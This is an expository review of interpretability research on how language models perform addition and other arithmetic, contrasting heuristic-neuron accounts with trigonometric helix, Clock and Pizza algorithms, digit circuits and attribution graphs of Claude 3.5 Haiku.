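A model could learn one way of doing arithmetic early in training and replace it later. To look for signs of this, Nikankin and colleagues examined published checkpoints, or snapshots from training, of Pythia-6.9B. They worked back from the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, in intervals of 10,000 steps to step 23,000, the first at which they judged the model's arithmetic to be good.

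The researchers first checked how many of the final heuristic neurons already had the same label at earlier checkpoints. The proportion grew steadily. Some neurons also had labels at an earlier checkpoint but lost them by the end. To see how much these mattered, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all the heuristic neurons it had at the time and once with only those that kept their labels to the end. On average, the neurons that kept their labels accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Those that lost them were therefore less important, though the average includes late checkpoints, which are bound to resemble the final one.

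Last, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the second knockout experiment at every checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered prompts per operator. Knocking out 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, while knocking out the same number of random heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They take this to mean that the heuristics were the main mechanism throughout training and did not replace an earlier one.

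That conclusion holds only from step 23,000 on, about a sixth of the way through training, so the study doesn't cover the period when the model was first learning to calculate. Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic even when fully trained, and a model as accurate as Llama3-8B might have developed differently.

### The same neurons in code and word problems

If the heuristic neurons do the arithmetic, a model should also use them when a sum appears in another form. Naganna and colleagues tested this with plain sums, Python code and word problems in Llama3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They ranked neurons by importance separately for each format, using prompts the model answered correctly, and then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the ranking.

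The researchers then kept only the shared neurons in the late layers and set the rest to their average activation. For addition and subtraction in Llama3-8B, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the full model. Faithfulness rose more gradually for multiplication and division. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, whereas ablating an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

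Their most striking experiment used problems that the model solves in one format but not in another. These are common in multiplication, where Llama3-8B was right on 97% of problems written as code, 75% of plain ones and 65% of word problems. The researchers ran the successful version, saved the shared neurons' activations at the last token and inserted them into the failed run. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of failed plain additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. It corrected about 90% of failed divisions when the activations came from word problems, but the results varied when they came from code. Inserting the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

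Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different circuit. The result is strong evidence that these neurons carry the answer, but weak evidence of how the model computed it. The saved activations came from a run in which the model correctly answered a problem with the same two numbers. If the neurons write the answer into the residual stream, copying their activity will also copy the answer, whether the model computed it with heuristics, column addition or another method.

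The labels are more relevant to the heuristics themselves. For addition in Llama3-8B, the researchers labelled the shared neurons separately in each format and counted the labels by family, which combines a type of rule with the number it applies to:

| Family of heuristic | Plain sums | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern of the result | 808 | 800 | 758 |
| Remainder of the result | 596 | 606 | 558 |
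| Range of the result | 387 | 389 | 411 |
| Digit pattern of an operand | 222 | 226 | 292 |
| Range of an operand | 167 | 96 | 175 |
| Range of both operands | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| Remainder of both operands | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Exact value of the result | 22 | 28 | 32 |
| Remainder of an operand | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Exact value of an operand | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Identical operands | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The three columns are very similar. But two formats could have the same totals even if individual neurons changed families, so Naganna and colleagues also checked each neuron. They compared the share whose families agreed exactly in all three formats with the share they would expect if they shuffled the labels among the neurons:

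| Operator | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Exact agreement | Agreement after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Exact agreement averages only 30.6%, which is well above chance, and the standard is strict. For addition, the 594 labelled neurons have almost four labels each for plain sums (2,304 in total), and a single extra family in one format prevents a match. When the researchers counted partial agreement, the families in any two formats overlapped by 75% on average. That figure somewhat overstates how consistent the labels are, because shuffling alone produced an overlap of 57% for multiplication, compared with an actual 76%.

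A neuron can also stay in the same family while its rule changes. For example, a neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 in plain sums and from 240 to 270 in code would belong to the same family in both. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that a shared set of neurons produces the answers than that each neuron follows a fixed rule.

### Steering the answer

Knocking out a neuron can show that it matters, but only by breaking the calculation. Du and colleagues instead tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the result, such as the last, from the activations of their 320 neurons. The classifier was more than 90% accurate, and they used its weights to rank the neurons by importance for each digit.

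To change a final 6 into a final 7, for instance, the researchers knocked out the 50 most important neurons for results ending in 6, then set the 50 most important neurons for results ending in 7 to their average activation on prompts with those results. The model might then answer "120 + 16 =" with 137. Across all pairs of digits, the method produced the intended last digit 81.4% of the time. A model that switched to a random wrong digit would produce the intended one about 11% of the time. The success rate was 68.1% for the tens digit, and 39.0% for the hundreds digit even with 100 neurons instead of 50.

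Success in changing the last digit depended heavily on the pair of digits. Changing 8 to 7 worked 99.9% of the time, but changing 9 to 4 worked only 21.9%. The method generally worked worst on digits four or five apart and much better on neighbouring digits. If each last digit had its own unrelated set of neurons, the distance between two digits should make no difference. Also steering neurons that respond to the operands raised the rate for 9 to 4 to 35.3%, which suggests that these neurons influence the answer too.

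The method was weaker in other models, averaging 49.4% for the last digit in Llama-3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama3-70B. For subtraction in Llama3-8B, it reached 61.4% using 150 neurons. Du and colleagues suspect the failures come from superposition, in which one neuron takes part in several unrelated functions.

They also steered Llama3-8B towards the right last digit on 388 sums it had got wrong, which corrected 213 of them. This requires knowing the right digit in advance, so it is not a practical way to improve a model's arithmetic. But it shows that, in more than half of these cases, the neurons needed to write the correct digit were available but had the wrong activations. Nikankin and colleagues had suggested that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, and that steering would not be enough.

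### How much a label means

Nikankin and colleagues' claim that 91% of the important neurons implement a known heuristic depends on the threshold of 0.6, which is harder to reach for some rules than for others.

Suppose a rule covers a share *p* of all *N* prompts. The labelling method takes the *k* = *pN* prompts to which the neuron responds most and counts how many fit the rule. If the neuron's responses have nothing to do with the rule, each of those *k* prompts still has a probability *p* of fitting it. The expected number of matches is *pk*, and after division by *k* the expected score is

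*pk* / *k* = *p*

The score of an unrelated neuron is therefore the share of prompts that the rule covers. For additions with operands from 0 to 300, this gives:

| Rule | Score expected by chance | Threshold as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| The first operand is even | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| The first operand is from 0 to 100 | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| The result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
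| The result ends in 8 | 0.10 | 6 |
| The result is from 150 to 180 | 0.057 | 11 |
| The result begins with 1, has three digits and ends in 2 | 0.016 | 37 |

The threshold is demanding for narrow rules, and a neuron that reaches it has a real connection with the rule. It is weak for parity, because neurons that respond to something related to parity can reach it too. A neuron that fired at random would still fail to reach it, since with more than 90,000 prompts its score would hardly ever differ from 0.50 by as much as 0.01.

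A neuron that responds only to the last digit of the first operand will score about 0.6 or higher for one of the two parity rules, whatever its pattern of response. The half of the prompts that it responds to most will have about five different last digits in the first operand, and at least three of those five must be even or at least three must be odd. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 will score about 0.6 for the odd rule, even though it has no particular connection with odd numbers.

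Overly broad labels are a known problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions of neurons and found that only five reliably gave a lower score to descriptions that were too broad or too narrow. One of its examples is a neuron that fires on pictures of cats and dogs. If the score is the share of the neuron's top pictures that fit the description, "animal" scores as high as "pet". If it is the share of pictures fitting the description on which the neuron fires, "dog" scores as high as "pet". Nikankin and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem by comparing two lists of equal length, which makes the two scores identical. But they use a single threshold, so an overlap of 0.6 still counts as equally strong evidence for every rule.

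Nikankin and colleagues derived their five types of rule from the important neurons, then found that 91% of those neurons fit them. We would expect a high figure from categories made to suit the data. Du and colleagues tried a similar method with 30 rules, one for each possible ones, tens and hundreds digit of the result, and only 66 of their 320 neurons (21%) got a label. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Du and colleagues left out rules about ranges, remainders and operands, but the gap shows how much the total depends on which rules a researcher allows.

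*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and reporting how much of the effect remains. The paper describes several methods that produce plausible explanations even for such networks. Its title refers to a similar false finding in neuroscience, where a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. Nikankin and colleagues have no random-weights baseline for the 91%. The shuffling test by Naganna and colleagues is a partial check, but it tests whether labels agree between formats, not whether the labels are correct.

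Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristics in terms people can recognise, and that the model may use different abstractions. They also tested only a sample of possible settings, so a neuron that fires when the second operand is between 105 and 205 would get the label "100 to 200". The neurons they could not label may follow rules that nobody has thought of.

### What the circuits leave out

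Both Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. selected neurons using only prompts that the model answered correctly. If a model sometimes used another procedure that usually failed, this method would miss it. The analysis of wrong answers has the same weakness because it relies on neurons selected from correct answers.

The sufficiency tests also left much of the network intact, because Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons only from the first MLP layer and from layer 16 onward. The 200 neurons kept per layer include unlabelled ones, so the tests do not show that the recognised heuristics are sufficient on their own.

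Naganna and colleagues left all attention heads and everything below layer 16 intact, and say their sufficiency claim applies only to the late MLP layers. The baseline for their faithfulness score is a model with every attention head and MLP neuron ablated, so the intact parts alone could account for some of the score. The comparison with random neurons is more reliable than the score because the intact parts contribute equally to both conditions.

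This weakens the evidence for Llama3-8B less than it might seem. The model first combines the two operands at the equals sign, in the second half of the network, so the earlier layers cannot have computed the sum.

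## Are the neurons parts of a single trigonometric algorithm?

Nearly four in five of the labels on Llama3-8B's addition neurons describe the result, as in "the result ends in 8". A neuron can respond to the last digit of a sum only if its input already depends on that digit, and the bag-of-heuristics account doesn't explain how that dependence arises. A rival account explains it by proposing that models place numbers on circles and add them by adding angles, in which case the heuristic neurons could be parts of one algorithm.

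### Adding angles in small networks

The idea of a trigonometric algorithm comes from small networks trained only on modular addition, in which counting restarts from 0 at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with a limit of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs, which it at first only memorised. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the other pairs correctly.

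The researchers then worked out from the weights what it had learned:

1. The network turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* into the point for *a* + *b*, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) – sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
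3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* – *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The network needs several circles because wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one on any single circle. With *k* = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores –0.99, so its total for the two circles is close to zero.

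The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. The five-circle formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, and when they removed all the others, its performance improved slightly.

Most neurons in this network use a single frequency. A neuron with *k* = 14 has a pattern that repeats about every 8 numbers, so on its own it would look much like a rule about remainders after division by 8. Neurons with simple patterns can therefore still be parts of a single algorithm, and we have to look at how they work together to tell whether they are.

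### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that networks can also use the same circles differently. When they trained one-layer networks on addition modulo 59, a standard transformer learned the Clock, but a version with fixed attention learned another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction determines which "slice" it is in, which gives the sum. The score for an answer *c* is |cos(*w*(*a* – *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* – *c*)), which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. In the fixed-attention network, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, and the Clock formula explained about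 75%.

The extra factor is a weakness because the average of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle is at the centre, which belongs to no slice. The network compensated by running several imperfect copies of the algorithm on different circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy was 32.8%, but with three it was 91.4%.

Circles in larger models are harder to interpret because both algorithms start with numbers on circles and end with a wave of scores that peaks at the right answer. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers need to know what happens in between.

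### Waves in a pre-trained model

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for similar structure in a model trained on ordinary text. They gave GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, extra training on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They converted each layer's output into logits for all the numbers and split these into waves of different periods. A wave of period 2 favours either the even or the odd numbers, one of period 10 favours every tenth number, and one with a very long period favours a broad region. Parts of a model's activity that represent numbers by such waves are called Fourier features.

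Apart from the long waves, the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For "Put together 15 and 93", for example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and most MLP layers also favoured numbers near 108. To test whether the model relied on the waves, the researchers filtered them out and measured its accuracy:

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
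| Long (period above about 10) | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short (period of about 10 or less) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fit this pattern. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. Long waves give the approximate size of the answer and short waves determine the exact number, much as range and remainder rules do in a bag of heuristics.

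GPT-2-XL had apparently learned the waves from ordinary text. A copy trained from random weights on sums alone had no waves in its number vectors and reached only 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2-small reached 54% when trained the same way, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it number vectors from a pre-trained model.

"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" reports similar periodic patterns in GPT-J, which was given four worked examples but no extra training. 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors of the older closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weak evidence for a trigonometric algorithm, because a bag of heuristics with strong rules for the last digit and weak rules for the answer's range would make the same errors.

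### The generalized helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives the most detailed rival account to the bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, with most of the detailed work on GPT-J. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right, compared with the 23% that Nikankin and colleagues measured with numbers up to 300. The prompts also differed, since Kantamneni and Tegmark instructed the model to output only a number.

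They propose that a model represents a number by its position on a line and on several circles at once. A line combined with one circle gives an ordinary helix, the shape of a spring, so they call the version with several circles a generalized helix. The vector for the number *a* is roughly

helix(*a*) = **C** · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/T₁), sin(2π*a*/T₁), …, cos(2π*a*/Tₖ), sin(2π*a*/Tₖ)]

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives nine functions of *a*, including the linear one. The matrix **C**, fitted to the model's activations, maps the values of these functions to a vector in the residual stream.

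With this representation, a model could add 47 and 38 by adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, each number is 36° further round than the one before, so a number's position depends only on its last digit. 47 is at 252° and 38 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the position of the digit 5. On the circle of period 100, each step is 3.6°, so 47 is at 169.2° and 38 is at 136.8°. These add up to 306°, the position of 85.

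The large circle seems to make the others unnecessary, but 84 and 86 are only 3.6° away from 85, and a small error would change the answer. The smaller circles separate these neighbours much more clearly. If all four circles have equal weight and each scores a candidate by the cosine of its angle from the sum, the totals are:

| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
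| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 75 or 95 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 35 | –1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 83 or 87 | 0.99 | 0.31 | –0.81 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 84 or 86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | –1.00 | 1.12 |

The closest competitors are 75 and 95. GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern, with 45.7% of its wrong numbers 10 too low and 27.9% 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They suspect that the errors arise when the model turns a correct internal sum into an answer.

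The circles can't separate 85 from 185 because both numbers have the same position on all four. The model needs something else to tell them apart, such as the line. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the internal result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model became more likely to answer 14, but also 114. They suggest that the model never represents the hundreds place in questions about months because the sums are always small.

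A line alone would not be precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

### Does GPT-J use the helix?

A formula can fit a model's activity without describing anything the model uses, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula with activation patching. They gave GPT-J a prompt such as "12 + 38 =" and replaced its activity at the first number with the formula's vector for 47. If the formula captures the information the model needs, the logit of 85 (47 + 38) should rise.

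With the model's real activity for 47, the logit rose by 8.34 on average at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A summary made of the nine principal components, the directions in which the activity varies most, raised it by 6.13. Circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with nine terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the same numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

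This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses a helix-like representation of the numbers it adds. To explain how it adds them, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose four stages:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, build the helix for *a* + *b*.
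4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Two measurements place the boundary between the last two stages after layer 18. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for *a* + *b* fits the MLPs' output increasingly well, and most of that output affects the answer through later layers. From layer 19, the helix fits the output less well, and the MLPs affect the logits more directly. At some layers, the nine-number helix for *a* + *b* describes the last position better than 27 principal components do.

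The attention heads mostly fit the proposed division of labour. Of the 20 most important, 11 carry the helices for *a* and *b*, 5 send the sum to the output, and 4 do some of each.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at individual neurons. They kept the most important 1% (4,587 neurons) and fixed the rest at their average activity, and the model still got 80% of the prompts right. They then described each neuron's input with a formula that combines linear and periodic terms in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, using the same four periods as the helix. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the neurons kept roughly 75% of their performance, which would be about 60% of prompts correct.

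So the formulas capture most, but not all, of what these neurons respond to. They are weaker evidence about how the model adds, because each formula includes terms in *a* + *b*. A good fit therefore shows that a neuron's input varies with the sum, but not how the model computed the sum.

### The missing step

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step of the Clock algorithm, which combines the angles of *a* and *b*, but they suspect that the MLPs perform it using the trigonometric identities above. The helix for *a* + *b* in all three models is weaker evidence for the Clock than they suggest, because the Pizza algorithm also produces a point on a circle for *a* + *b*, as would any other method that stores its answer in this form. One way to distinguish the two algorithms in GPT-J would be to test whether its confidence in correct answers depends on the difference between *a*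 and *b*, as it would under the Pizza formula.

The fit for the sum is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, even though it is the most accurate of the three models at addition, at 98%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that its gated MLPs, which multiply two matches together, lead it to use additional or modified algorithms. They point out that Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama3-8B whose patterns look different from those in GPT-J. The helix may therefore be only one of several methods the model uses at once. The most detailed evidence for each account comes from a different model, so part of the disagreement may reflect a difference between GPT-J and the Llama models.

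### Why a last-digit neuron needs an earlier step

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A simple argument shows that many heuristic neurons can work only after something else has combined the two numbers.

A neuron that fires when a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second exceeds a threshold cannot pick out the sums ending in 5. Ten pairs of last digits give a 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and so on up to 9 and 6. Each digit appears once in the first position and once in the second, and the same is true of the ten pairs that give a 6. The neuron's average input is therefore the same for both endings, whatever contributions it assigns to the digits, so no threshold can separate them.

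Circles alone don't solve this problem. Suppose a neuron reads the period-10 circle and responds most strongly to 47 + 38, where the contributions from both numbers are at their highest. Its response to 42 + 43 will be the lowest possible, even though that sum is also 85, because 42 is opposite 47 on the circle and 43 is opposite 38.

The argument applies to rules about last digits and remainders, but not to rules about size. If the contributions are the two numbers themselves, they add up to the sum, and a neuron can fire when the sum is above 150 without any earlier step. The argument also leaves out the rescaling that models apply before each layer, and it applies only to neurons that don't multiply their inputs. A gated neuron can do some of the combining itself by multiplying a contribution from one number by a contribution from the other, but one product is usually not enough. For example,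 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) is half of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) plus half of cos(*w*(*a* – *b*)), so other neurons have to cancel the second part.

The layers where each account places its neurons in GPT-J support this reading. Nikankin and colleagues analysed the neurons from layer 17 to layer 27, the last. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that layers 19 to 27 mostly read a sum that earlier layers have built. So on the Clock account, the addition is mostly done before the last nine of the eleven layers that Nikankin and colleagues searched for heuristic neurons.

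Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a neuron whose input depends mainly on one period of the sum often raises the logits of numbers with the same period. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 and raises the logits of numbers ending in 5 is what Nikankin and colleagues call a direct heuristic. The circles could therefore describe how the model computes the sum, while the bag of heuristics describes how it reads out the answer.

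### Looking for the addition in Llama

The best evidence on the missing step comes from Feucht and colleagues, who identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform much of the computation for addition. The model also uses these neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours.

To find where the model combines its inputs, they searched the last position for small sets of directions that carry the two inputs or the result. They counted a set as successful if replacing the activity in those directions changed the answer as predicted. For months, weekdays and hours, they could control each input more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, control over the input month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while control over the result reached 100%. This MLP therefore appears to take the two inputs and output their sum.

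The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and its value vector points into the plane of the circle with that period. Each neuron pushes in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the prompt. In the researchers' example, "four hours after 18:00", the pushes on each plotted circle add up to an arrow that points close to the position of 22.

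Feucht and colleagues also found that in about 17 of the 28 neurons, the two multiplied matches depend on different inputs for questions about months, weekdays and hours. In neuron 8887, for example, one match responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. The argument about last digits requires a product of this kind.

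For plain addition, however, all 28 neurons use both matches to read both numbers. The two numbers were also harder to separate before layer 18, which suggests that the model has already started to combine them by then. The evidence is therefore clearer for months than for plain addition, and it does not show that the neurons follow the trigonometric identities exactly.

The circles affect the answer. The researchers trained probes to find them in ordinary sums, then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers about months. For "four months after March", the internal sum is 7. Changing the positions on the circles to match 6 should produce June instead of July. Across the tasks, changes like this generally moved probability to the intended answer. The researchers had to make the new signal ten times its normal strength, so other activity probably carries some of the result.

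These neurons fit parts of both accounts. Each one follows a simple numerical pattern and adds a fixed vector, as in a bag of heuristics. But the vectors are arranged so that together they point to the correct angle, which we would have no reason to expect from unrelated rules. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the circuit as a general algorithm made up of parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone. For instance, 14 falls at the same point on the circle of period 5 as 4, 9 and 19. A rule such as "the result ends in 8" is ambiguous in the same way, so this ambiguity does not distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics.

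### Separate digits

Heuristic neurons could also be parts of a structure based on digits instead of angles. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo 2 7B. They selected neurons whose activity best distinguished the pairs of digits being added in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then replaced one group's activity with its activity on another sum.

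If the original prompt is "347 + 231 =" and the units group comes from "261 + 512 =", the answer should change from 578 to 573. In Llama3-8B, these replacements produced the intended answer for 51% of additions when they targeted the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Most other combinations of digits gained little probability. However, the groups contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer on average, so the method doesn't isolate a small mechanism.

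Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are partly fragments of these digit circuits. They looked at the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each digit in each layer and found that a neuron's pattern usually matched its digit group. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They describe this check as preliminary.

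Sums with a carry can help test whether the model handles digits separately or combines rough size with the last digit. Suppose the original sum is 347 + 231 = 578 and the units group now comes from 347 + 415 = 762. Separate digits would give 572, while rough size and last digit would give 582, the closest number to 578 that ends in 2. Across 200 pairs with a carry, probability rose much more for answers like 572 than for answers like 582. This favours separate digits, although some pairs do not distinguish the two accounts because the nearest number with the new last digit keeps the old tens digit.

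### Beyond addition

Nikankin and colleagues replied to the work on Fourier features before the helix paper appeared. They object that Zhou and colleagues studied only addition, mainly in a model with extra arithmetic training. They consider Fourier features "only a partial view", because many other features, and heuristics that rely on these features, also contribute to the answer. The heuristics could still take circles as inputs. One neuron they found in Llama3-8B's first MLP layer fires on numbers ending in 8, so it has a period of 10.

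Their objection is strongest for multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test in GPT-J on five other tasks, with these results for the best layer:

| Task | Real activity | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* – 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| *a* ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
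| Solve *x* – *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The helix does well on subtraction but worse than the principal components on multiplication, division and the simple equation. The number vectors must contain information that the model uses for these tasks but the helix leaves out. Adding angles wouldn't multiply two numbers, so even with a perfect helix the model would need a different procedure for multiplication.

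There is also no matching circle for some heuristics, such as the multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 and the rules about remainders after division by 3 or 7. For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 but reliably recovered only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the heuristic neurons for addition are parts of this system, their remainder labels should mostly involve divisors such as 2 and 5, with few for 3, 7 or 13. Counting the labels by divisor, separately for addition and multiplication, would be an easy way to test this.

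## Do other models and other methods show the same picture?

Most of the neuron-level evidence comes from Llama models, so it could reflect a peculiarity of those models or of studying neurons one at a time. The best check is Anthropic's study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers examined features, which a second network learns, instead of the model's own neurons. They also found simple numerical patterns working in parallel, but these fit together in a more orderly way than "bag" suggests.

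### Tracing features instead of neurons

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method that Lindsey and colleagues applied to Haiku. Its main tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can help reproduce the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises having many features active at once, which favours features that fire rarely and that people can often interpret. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, but typically only about a hundred are active at any token.

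To explain a single answer, the researchers build an attribution graph, which maps how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output:

1. They run the prompt with features in place of MLP neurons, but keep the attention patterns from the original run.
2. Where the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, they add the missing part back as an "error node". The result then matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt.
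3. They calculate the effect of each feature on each later one. This is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the earlier feature's activation and *w* is the combined weight of the direct paths between the two.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.
5. They group features with similar meanings, then change the activity of a group in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

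The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, and two systems can give the same output for different reasons.

Lindsey and colleagues also used operand plots for arithmetic. They ran Haiku on 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign, as in the neuron grids for Llama3-8B. A feature for sums ending in 5 shows up as thin diagonal lines ten apart, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 as separate dots.

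### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows what the paths for rough size and last digit consist of. Simplified, the features in each are:

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
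| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The two results together favour 95. The estimate can be slightly wrong because the last digit corrects it. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, at 3 away, and the next closest is 85, at 7 away. Combining the two results gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

This method needs no separate step for carrying, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes the 1 that schoolchildren carry from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column. If the estimate is off by between 5 and 15, the answer will be wrong by exactly 10. Most of GPT-J's wrong answers in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments were off by 10, although that model may add in a different way.

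Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle row "lookup table" features, because they link a property of the two numbers directly to a property of the sum. Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. That table has only 55 entries if 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 count as one, and it gives the last digit of the sum for numbers of any size.

A lookup table also avoids the difficulty that a simple threshold neuron has with last digits, by working in stages. For example, suppose one early feature contributes 1 when either number ends in 6, and another contributes 1 when either ends in 9. A lookup-table feature that needs more than 1.5 to fire will respond only when both endings are present. A later feature can then detect every sum ending in 5, without using circles, by combining input from five table entries: 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

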